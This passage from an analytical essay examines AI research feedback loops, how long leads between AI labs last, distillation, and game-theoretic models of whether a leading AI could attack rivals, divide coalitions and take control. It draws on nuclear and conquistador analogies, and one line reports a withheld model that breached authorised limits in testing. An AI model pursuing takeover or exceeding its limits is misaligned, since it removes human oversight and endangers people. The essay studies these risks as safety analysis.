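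Reasonable changes to the inputs can reverse that conclusion. One estimate in the paper's survey of the evidence is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% is enough. The 9% is also an average. If AI had been useless to researchers for the first eight points and the whole gain had come in the last eight, the recent figure would be 17%, which is above the original threshold.

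Other evidence suggests smaller gains. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point. Research also speeds up by less than programming does. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their estimate suggests that the loop is within a factor of a few of the threshold, probably below it.

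Any acceleration might also be narrow. AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and skill at these may be enough to keep improving algorithms. A company could then have AIs that were extraordinary at optimising code but only somewhat better than before at running factories or winning political support. A narrow acceleration could still do harm, because breaking into a rival's computers is more like programming than like running a factory.

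Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and that AI's part in building AI has sped up progress. This conflicts less with the calibration than it seems to, because people use the term both for any such feedback and for feedback strong enough to keep progress accelerating without help.

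A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% a point, its strength is a little under 0.6, so a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to nearly 0.6% more, then about 0.3% more, and so on. The total is about 2.3%, but the process stops unless people keep adding researchers and chips. Amodei also says the whole industry is experiencing this feedback, and if several laboratories have loops of similar strength, the loops alone give none of them a longer lead.

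## How long leads in AI have lasted

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no other company had a comparable model, and OpenAI also had the most users and the most revenue. Since then, several American companies have held the lead at different times, and Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI in revenue. If early leads in AI tend to grow, OpenAI should be far ahead by now. A second group of developers, mostly Chinese, has stayed some months behind the leading American companies throughout.

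The length of that lag partly tests the growth models described earlier. If every project follows the same curve, a follower's lag in months stays constant, however fast the curve rises. If the leader takes resources from its rivals, the lag keeps growing.

### Turnover at the top

The most useful public record is the Epoch Capabilities Index. To combine many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI assumes that a model's result on a test depends on the model's capability C, the test's difficulty D, and a number a for how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones:

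expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should get half the marks. Epoch fits the values of C, D and a together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

GPT-4 held first place for about a year. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest run, at just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Epoch counted 17 changes at the top after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024 and before the count ended in June 2026. The median model stayed in first place for about seven weeks.

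Some of the 17 changes were a company replacing its own model, so the total makes the race look closer than it was. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, OpenAI's o1 follows o1-mini, and o3-pro follows o3. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, counts the lead passing from one company to another 12 times between GPT-4 and a recent record of 174 points.

Many of the margins were also too small to measure. GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 points and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, but each score has an uncertainty range about ten points wide.

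The timing of releases also affects the ranking. Korinek and Vipra noticed in 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly released an update shortly after a rival took first place from it. A company that does this may have had the better model ready before it lost the lead.

First place can also change hands often while the companies further back stay just as far behind. Suppose two companies each release a model every 14 weeks, seven weeks apart, and each new model beats all earlier ones. First place changes every seven weeks, but neither company gains on the other, and a third company that starts seven months behind can stay seven months behind. Chinese developers have been in roughly the third company's position. Epoch AI finds that every model to lead its index since 2023 came from the United States.

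### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI found that the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months, or 8 points on its index.

The four-month figure uses a generous definition of catching up. Epoch counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model's lead is statistically significant. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag is six months. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

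Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how much the definition of a lead matters. It scored 151.6 points on its release in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It was eight and a half months behind counting from GPT-5, which it beat, but five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which it didn't beat. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to the US and Chinese models, which avoids this choice but can hide a sudden jump by either side.

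These measures all look backwards, so if the leader has just pulled away, they won't show it for some time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another index in June 2026, matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 already had 60 points, and nobody could tell in June how long an open-weight model would take to reach that.

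Developers may also tune open-weight models to do well on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may instead arise because private testers often run open models through outside providers, whose versions can perform worse.

Tests of hacking ability show similar lags. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks and on breaking into simulated company networks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to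 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. But it warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that the successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

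### The United States and China

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch's index, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found a similar gap in April 2026, when it put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

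In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked first in front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), ahead of every American model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the race had changed overnight. But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that the model scored only about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was about six months behind overall. Near the end of 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the American lead over China at six and a half months.

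Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which can be misleading. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, compared with 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

A percentage gap can shrink even when the follower is not catching up. This can happen, for example, on a test with a difficulty of 145 and *a* = 0.25 when the follower always stays 8 index points behind, or about seven months at the recent pace.

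| Leader's index score | Leader's test result | Follower's test result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 157 | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 165 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

The gap falls because the leader has almost no marks left to gain. Harder tests would open it up again.

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites another figure from Stanford's AI Index, a gap of 2.7% in March 2026. This compares ratings of 1,503 and 1,464, which are based on users' votes. Only the 39-point difference is meaningful, and it implies that the American model would win about 56% of votes between the two. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings wouldn't change that share, but it would cut the percentage gap to 1.6%.

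### Revenue

OpenAI has also lost its early lead in sales, which was larger than its lead on most tests. The table shows annualised revenue, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | about $6 billion | about $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion | about $9 billion |
| August 2026 | over $40 billion | over $65 billion |

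None of these figures are audited. Sherwood News attributes OpenAI's first two figures to the company's finance chief, and Anthropic supplied its own figure for early 2025. OpenAI's August figure comes from *The Business Times*. Reuters relied on a single unnamed source for its Anthropic figure, although *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives the same number. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's revenue near $70 billion. A rise from just over $40 billion to $70 billion in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the two reports may be measuring different things. The safest reading is that the companies had similar revenue by autumn 2026, and that which earned more is uncertain.

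Annualised figures also make fast-growing companies look larger than they are. If Anthropic's annualised revenue grew at a steady percentage rate from $9 billion to $65 billion in the first seven months of 2026, the company took in about $16.5 billion during those months.

Even with these doubts, a sixfold lead disappeared in less than two years, which is evidence against the idea that the first company to win customers keeps them. It's weaker evidence that the market is open to everyone, because China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

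### How the followers keep up

Chinese companies have stayed close to the leading American companies, which have roughly 16 times as much computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that this advantage should put the American companies about 13 months ahead.

That estimate fits the growth rates given earlier. If more chips and better algorithms together multiply effective computing power about 13-fold a year, making up a 16-fold disadvantage takes log 16 / log 13 = 1.08 years, or 13 months. Doubling the American advantage to 32-fold would add only about three months.

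The measured lag is about half as long. The institute attributes the difference to Chinese companies training on the output of American models. ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting" because ideas and materials reach followers in several ways. The term comes from cycling, where riders save effort by staying close behind the leader.

A leader that publishes its methods can help its rivals catch up. Google's researchers developed and published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models, whose rise surprised Google. Followers can benefit even when the leader doesn't publish its method. For example, several companies built their own versions of OpenAI's o1 within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives another example, in which a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

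**Staff moves.** Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, whose Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 in first place after a year. But people also move to the leaders, who can pay more. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch essay, estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. He doubts that staff moves and published ideas make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power, because the leaders benefit from both too.

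**Training on a rival's output**, usually called distillation, helps followers much more than leaders. The follower sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters, into one with 32 billion. The smaller model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition where R1 had scored 79.8%. There is a limit to how much a small model can learn this way, since a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%.

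Ho tentatively guesses that distillation helps as much as having several times as much computing power. The think tank's estimate implies something similar, since halving a 13-month lag has about the same effect as a fourfold increase in computing power.

Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled its models on a large scale. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Anthropic traced over 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. ChinaTalk describes a later campaign by Alibaba, with 151 million exchanges. Several Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on distillation, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its competitors. But American developers have documented large-scale distillation, and it would help explain how the followers stay so close.

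Specialist companies sell training exercises and datasets to several AI developers. According to ChinaTalk, the leading developers pay a premium for the newest ones, and the same material often costs far less some months later. Developers that are behind can therefore wait and give their models the same training for much less money.

### Chips, costs and hidden models

These channels may become less useful. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be copying it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. ChinaTalk is cautious about these defences because customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes. It also notes that resellers outside the United States offer access to Claude through proxies.

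The American government has also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in other countries. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November 2026 that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had allegedly delayed its releases as a result. It forecast that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. A recent change in the index's method makes this 18-point gap hard to compare with earlier ones.

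Computing power is also concentrated within the United States. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Google controls more of it than any other company. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that large American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. If spending stays that unequal, the gap in computing power will probably not close soon.

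The cost of a training run has risen too. By the estimates Grogan collects, GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 about $500 million in early 2025, a rise of more than 11,000-fold. Grogan still thinks training is no lasting barrier, partly because GPT-5 used less computing power for its initial training than GPT-4.5. But the experiments that make a cheaper final run possible also cost money. Rising costs can also reduce the number of companies able to compete, even while the remaining ones overtake each other every few weeks.

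Public rankings also leave out models that companies keep to themselves, and there were several in 2026. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by another unreleased model, The Next Web reported. OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities.

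ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead over China because American companies often hold back their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The adjustment is its author's personal estimate, but two months is longer than the seven weeks that a typical model spends in first place. An American company that holds its models back two months longer than a rival could therefore rank second publicly while having the better model in private. This makes the turnover on Epoch's index good evidence about products but much weaker evidence about which laboratory is ahead.

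Holding a model back can also lengthen a lead, because competitors can't train on the output of a model they can't use. ChinaTalk suggests that if American companies waited six months longer before each release, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new output to train on.

### If AI does most of the research

The record since 2023 is strong evidence against the claim that any early lead in AI grows by itself. OpenAI had the best model and the most revenue, but it held neither advantage securely. Followers haven't clearly fallen further behind either, although the measurements are too rough to detect a change of a month or two.

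Leads in AI may not fade naturally. The Institute for Progress estimates that the American advantage in chips would produce a lead of about 13 months, but that copying removes half of it. A leader that stopped the copying could get further ahead without progressing any faster itself.

A constant lag would also matter more if research sped up. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a four-month lag equals about 5 points. If progress were five times as fast, the same lag would equal about 23 points, close to the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Followers would need to copy faster to stay as close as they are now.

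Followers might not be able to keep up. Hiring a rival's researcher takes time, and Ho suggests that a company that learned a competitor's method immediately might still need three months to train a model with it. He also expects the leaders to run more of the best AIs on their own research, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of computing power stayed the same. In April 2026 he thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. But followers could also use their own AIs to copy faster, as Davidson replied to Kokotajlo.

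There is very little data on which effect would be stronger. Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that Claude led 26% of its research, so nearly all of the record comes from a period when people led most of the work. If one laboratory's AIs began to pull ahead, the first evidence would probably be a growing gap between its unreleased models and its rivals' unreleased models, which no public index measures.

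## Whether a lead can be turned into control

A laboratory whose AIs had pulled ahead in private would still have to use that lead before its rivals caught up. Whether it had enough time would depend on how fast it could attack, how fast a rival could protect itself, and whether rivals or governments acted together against it.

### A race between attack and defence

In a draft paper on the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce this contest to four lengths of time:

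- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the start of an AI's existence until it is pursuing its own goals and is able to plan an attack or a defence.
- Attack time (AT) is how long it then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs to plan and set up a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is how long after the leader the rival begins its own takeoff.

If the leader's takeoff begins on day 0, its attack arrives on day TT + AT. The rival begins LT days later, so its defence is ready on day LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if its attack comes first:

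TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

TT appears on both sides, so we can subtract it:

AT < LT + DT

For example, the lag might be 60 days, the attack time 6 days and the defence time 3 days. If takeoff lasts 10 days, the attack arrives on day 16 and the defence would be ready on day 73. If takeoff lasts 1,000 days, they fall on days 1,006 and 1,063. The leader has 57 days to spare in both cases.

This contradicts Bostrom, who argued that the speed and shape of takeoff affect whether one project wins. In one of his examples, two projects are six months apart. Each needs nine months to reach the point where its AI drives most of its own improvement, then three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before the rival's AI drives most of its own improvement. Bostrom considers this a decisive advantage because the rival would be so much weaker.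 In the simple model, relative strength makes no difference, because a completed defence stops any attacker.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that takeoff would matter again if the outcome of a fight depended on relative strength. Economists who study conflict often assume that the probability of a side with strength A beating a side with strength B is A^m / (A^m + B^m), where m measures how much strength counts. When m is 3, a leader twice as strong as its rival wins 89% of the time, and one ten times as strong wins 99.9% of the time. The same lead in months then gives a better chance of winning when capability is growing faster.

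The two takeoffs must also be equally long for TT to cancel. If the rival copied the leader's methods and completed its takeoff in 40 fewer days, a 60-day lag at the start would shrink to 20 days by the end.

### How much the numbers can tell us

Nobody knows these times exactly, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat them as normally distributed and calculate the chance that the leader wins. The table shows their two examples, taking the unit to be a day.

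| Average lag | Average attack time | Average defence time | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | Almost 1 |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | About 0.003 |

In the second example, the attack arrives 12 days too late on average. The standard deviations are 3 days each for the lag and the attack and 1 day for the defence, which combine to about 4.4 days. The leader wins only if the overall timing is at least 12 days better for it than average, or about 2.75 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.003.

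Such extreme answers depend on knowing the times to within a few days. If we keep the same averages but use exponential distributions, which make each time about as uncertain as it is long, the leader's chance becomes about 94% in the first example and 39% in the second. The chance in the second example is now more than a hundred times its original value.

The lag is the only input with much data behind it, and that data describes companies' models, not independent AIs. For attack and defence, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on computer security research, which suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that the advantage can pass to defenders as investment grows. A simple illustration is a system with 100 flaws, where an attack succeeds if the attacker finds at least one that the defender missed.

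| Each side's chance of finding any given flaw | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

Better AI would help both sides look for flaws, so it would favour the attacker at first and the defender only when the search was almost complete. A defender might do better than the table suggests, since it can look at its own code before anyone else.

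The model also counts an action as an "attack" only if it permanently disempowers a rival that hasn't set up a defence. Shutting down a rival's computers for a week wouldn't count if the rival's developer could restore the system from a backup. The attack time is therefore the time needed to make sure the rival never returns, which might be far longer than the time needed to break in.

Even after a complete victory in the model, the winner would face human governments. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that disempowering humanity would probably look more like a conventional war, which their model doesn't describe well. A lead in commercial AI may also be less useful in a war than it appears. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that companies succeed with AI where data is plentiful, training opportunities are frequent and the law protects business, whereas wars are rare, confusing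 and lawless. An AI that had never fought a war would have to learn from simulations, and its first real attempt might decide the outcome.

### Costs, doubt and several rivals

An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. Let V be the value it puts on a successful attack, F the value of a failed one and N the value of leaving its rival alone. If p is its chance of success, it does better to attack when

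p > (N − F) / (V − F)

| Success (V) | Not attacking (N) | Failure (F) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 0 | 95% |

When an attacker would lose little by failing, as in the second row, even a small chance of success justifies an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect the leader to attack and the follower to defend in most cases, unless a failed attack would bring serious retaliation or the loss of valuable trade. But an AI that was nearly satisfied with its share of the world, as in the third row, would not attack even with a 92% chance of success.

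The follower can attack too, though it starts later. It succeeds only if the leader is slow to defend itself, so that AT + LT is less than DT. The leader may also strike while the follower is preparing its attack.

If one AI is 60 days behind another, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, an attack by the leader will succeed and an attack by the other will fail. An AI that thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind would therefore give its own attack a 50% chance of success. It also has more reason to defend itself, because its rival may already be preparing an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that keeping AIs uncertain about which of them leads would make attacks less likely.

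That conclusion depends on the assumption that a completed defence protects against every attacker from then on. If defence takes longer than attack, or if defences soon become obsolete, an AI that fears attack can protect itself only by attacking first. The economist Thomas Schelling described this danger between nuclear powers as the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Uncertainty about who leads could then make war more likely.

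More rivals make it harder for one AI to win, since it has to defeat them all. In one illustration, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume a 90% chance that the lag is the longest of the three times and a 2% chance that the defence time is. The leader wins in either case, so it has at least a 92% chance of beating a single rival. If its chance against each of ten rivals were exactly 92% and the contests were independent, its chance of beating all ten would be 0.92^10, or about 43%.

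The contests are unlikely to be independent. If the ten rivals use similar software, an attack that works on one will probably work on the others, and the chance of beating all ten could be as high as 92%. If each rival had its own weakness, and any plan that failed against one would work on the other nine, the chance could fall as low as 20%. The leader would also have to divide its resources between ten attacks, though the rivals furthest behind would have less time to prepare.

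The model also leaves out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think bargaining would often fail because, as with a merger, each side could lie about its strength or break the deal. If the follower paid the leader not to attack, the payment would also make the leader stronger. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies the same reasoning to people and AIs, and adds that an AI's capabilities are hard to measure. Trade improves the prospects for a deal, since a leader that needs what its rival produces would lose something by destroying it.

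### Coalitions against the leader

Rivals can join forces against a leader. A leader that could beat any one of them might lose to several together, and all of them have a reason to stop it before it grows too strong. In multiplayer strategy games, when one player's empire starts growing faster and faster, the others routinely stop fighting each other and attack it.

If strengths simply add up, and a leader is N times as strong as each of its equally matched rivals, more than N rivals must combine to outmatch it. A leader four months ahead is twice as strong as each rival if strength doubles every four months, so a coalition needs three members. If strength doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as strong and the coalition needs 17. Few AI industries would have that many serious competitors. The coalition also has to agree on a plan before its members fall further behind, and each member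 would prefer the others to do the fighting.

The leader can also try to divide its rivals. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) uses game theory to study why people threatened by AI fight among themselves, particularly those worried about present harms and those worried about future ones. Its model helps explain why groups facing a common threat benefit from uniting, and why whoever threatens them benefits from splitting them. A leading AI could offer one rival a safe share of resources to stay out of the coalition, but this would work only if the rival believed the promise.

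In the model in Nathan Langley's preprint on competition for resources, a coalition can stop an outside leader, but one of its own members then becomes dominant. *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, an earlier post he published under the name ninjahawk, gives an example in which a coalition of eight members, each with a capability of about 1, faces a leader with 1.1. The coalition gets 88% of the resources, but each member gets only 11%. The leader gets 12% and still reaches the point of accelerating growth first.

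If resources were directly proportional to capability, the nine systems would have got exactly the same shares without a coalition, so the members' agreement to cooperate would not have changed anything that affects the race. If resources were instead proportional to the square of capability, and the coalition competed as one body with a capability of 8, it would get about 98% of the resources. Each member would have over 12%, and the leader under 2%.

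Langley also reports simulations that have not been peer reviewed. They compare no cooperation, ideal cooperation against whichever system leads, and cooperation only when it is advantageous. One system became dominant in every trial, after an average of 10.09 units of time under each rule. If the cooperating systems had held back one leader after another, we would expect dominance to take longer. The identical averages suggest that cooperation hardly affected growth in these simulations.

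A coalition could still plausibly produce its own leader if members keep whatever their own capability earns. If they divided everything equally, and each found further progress harder as it advanced, the stronger members would grow by a smaller percentage than the weaker ones, which would catch up. The members could also put all their resources into one jointly controlled AI. Langley regards such a merger as a new single competitor, but the members might still share control of it, resulting in a singleton that belonged to a coalition.

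### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs for just over four years, from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949. That is much longer than the recent gaps between leading AI developers.

| End of year | American nuclear weapons | Soviet nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
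| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |

The American figures come from declassified records, and the Soviet ones are estimates. For most of the American nuclear monopoly, the arsenal was too small for the United States to conquer or permanently disarm a country as large as the Soviet Union. In April 1947, officials told President Truman that none of the bombs was assembled.

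In May 1949, a committee of American officers led by Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack could kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but wouldn't by itself force a Soviet surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. In the attack and defence model, the United States had a long lag in its favour, but its attack time was even longer.

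Several prominent people nevertheless favoured using the monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. John von Neumann favoured a preventive attack. Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950. NSC 68, a government strategy paper, had already argued that such a war would be morally repugnant to many Americans and might not end in victory.

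The United States also tried to use its lead to secure an international agreement. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activities. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. A United Nations commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

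If the plan had succeeded, it would have been a step towards a singleton run by agreement. It failed partly because the Soviet Union expected to build its own bomb and didn't want to accept a permanent disadvantage. A follower that expects to catch up in four months might be even less willing to accept one.

The American government also misjudged how long its lead would last. On 20 September 1949, about three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA circulated an estimate that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953. A government that thinks it has four more years has little reason to act immediately. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had supplied the design of an American bomb, which Soviet scientists copied closely.

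The Cold War is evidence against the simple argument that weaker powers will form a coalition against the strongest. Most countries in western Europe allied with the United States, the strongest power in the world, because they feared the Soviet Union more. The political scientist Stephen Walt later argued that states form alliances against whichever state seems most threatening, which depends on its distance and intentions as well as its strength. Other AIs and their owners might therefore side with a leading AI that seemed friendly.

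The development of the atomic bomb fits Langley's result better. Britain and Canada contributed scientists and materials to the wartime American project. In 1946, Congress passed a law that cut off most nuclear cooperation with other countries, including Britain, which didn't test its own bomb until 1952. The United States kept the bomb to itself even though the allies had pooled resources, which Langley's coalition members can't fully do. But it didn't become a singleton, because the Soviet Union, another wartime ally, soon had the bomb too.

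### Why an AI might act where the United States did not

The United States could produce more bombs each year and had a large advantage into the early 1950s, so the small arsenal of 1946 can't be the whole explanation. Bostrom discusses the nuclear monopoly in *Superintelligence* and gives several reasons why an AI might be less restrained:

- People usually gain less from each extra amount of wealth or power, while an AI could have a goal that twice the resources would serve twice as well.
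- People follow moral rules even when breaking them would help them to get what they want, but an AI might simply choose whatever best serves its goal.
- A government can't easily predict how a war would end, and an AI might be able to predict it better.
- Leaders depend on officials and soldiers who may refuse to carry out the plan, which loyal copies of an AI wouldn't do.
- Conquest costs people lives and money, and an AI might find a cheaper method.

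The point about extra resources fits the earlier decision rule. Suppose that trying to take the whole world and failing would leave an actor with nothing. Someone who values half the world almost as much as all of it would need to be nearly certain of victory before risking that half. An AI whose satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources would take the gamble at any chance above 50%.

But an AI with such a goal wouldn't necessarily attack. If it already controls 80% of the resources and expects to keep them, attacking makes sense only if its chance of success is above 80%. Fear of losing its share would be a stronger motive to attack than wanting more. Developers might also give their AIs goals for which the value of extra resources levels off, or rules that forbid violence. Today's frontier models learn from human writing and then from further training in how to behave, so they won't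 necessarily act as if they were maximising one simple quantity. They can still behave badly without pursuing a fixed plan for the world.

Human owners may also make the decision. A company or government with the best AI would have officials who disagreed, feared prosecution or objected to killing people. If AIs could do those officials' work, a small group at the top would need fewer people to cooperate, which would greatly weaken one of the restraints that existed in 1945.

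AI would also be better suited to controlling a country than atomic bombs were. Bombs could have destroyed Soviet cities, but the United States would have needed a large army of occupation to govern them. AIs could in principle run factories, read documents and direct security forces. A leader would still need physical control of enough machines to make people obey, so this difference would matter most once robots were common.

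### Conquests by small forces

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) gives three cases that suggest the opposite. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor. From 1507, Afonso de Albuquerque used a small number of Portuguese ships and a few thousand men to seize important ports around the Indian Ocean, including Goa and Malacca.

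Kokotajlo argues that these men began with a tiny share of the region's resources and with technology that was better, but not overwhelmingly better. They also had experience and used diplomacy cleverly. An AI might therefore gain control with only a modest technological lead, if it was also good at strategy and persuasion. If he is right, someone who judges the danger by comparing two sides' computing power or economic output could badly underestimate it.

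Historians have criticised the familiar story of a few Europeans defeating whole empires. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall stresses the role of local allies and shows that the conquest long remained incomplete. About 900 Spaniards took part in the final siege of the Aztec capital, alongside tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs. Smallpox had already killed many of the defenders. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war between two Inca brothers. Even so, an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

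Technology still mattered. The historian Camilla Townsend argues that steel, horses and ships explain Spanish success better than the legend that the Aztecs took Cortés for a god. The defenders had only a few years to respond to equipment that Europeans had developed over many centuries. Some Inca forces learned to use captured horses and weapons, but only after losing their capital. An AI developer's rivals would start with technology much closer to its own.

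Afonso's case is useful because new diseases can't explain his success, and many of his opponents already had guns. But he controlled ports and sea routes, not the interior of Asia, and gaining a profitable position in a system is much easier than controlling it. J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that the Portuguese depended on the tolerance of large Asian states that cared more about land than the sea. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, and Chinese fleets defeated Portuguese ships in the early 1520s.

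Choosing three famous successes also makes conquest look easier than it was. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, of whom four are known to have survived. An AI that copied Cortés's boldness might fail as Narváez did. That possibility is less reassuring if many AIs or their owners try, since only one attempt has to succeed.

The alliances in Mexico also complicate the argument that weaker powers will stop the strongest. The Tlaxcalans allied with the Spanish against the Aztec Empire, the strongest state they knew, and so helped a newcomer that later ruled both peoples. AI companies or governments could make a similar mistake by accepting help from a capable AI against a more familiar rival. But Cortés and Pizarro didn't keep the power they won. The Spanish crown soon removed Cortés as governor, and supporters of a rival conquistador killed Pizarro in 1541. Control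 passed to the crown, which could send more ships, officials and soldiers than the conquistadors could.

### Deterrence by sabotage

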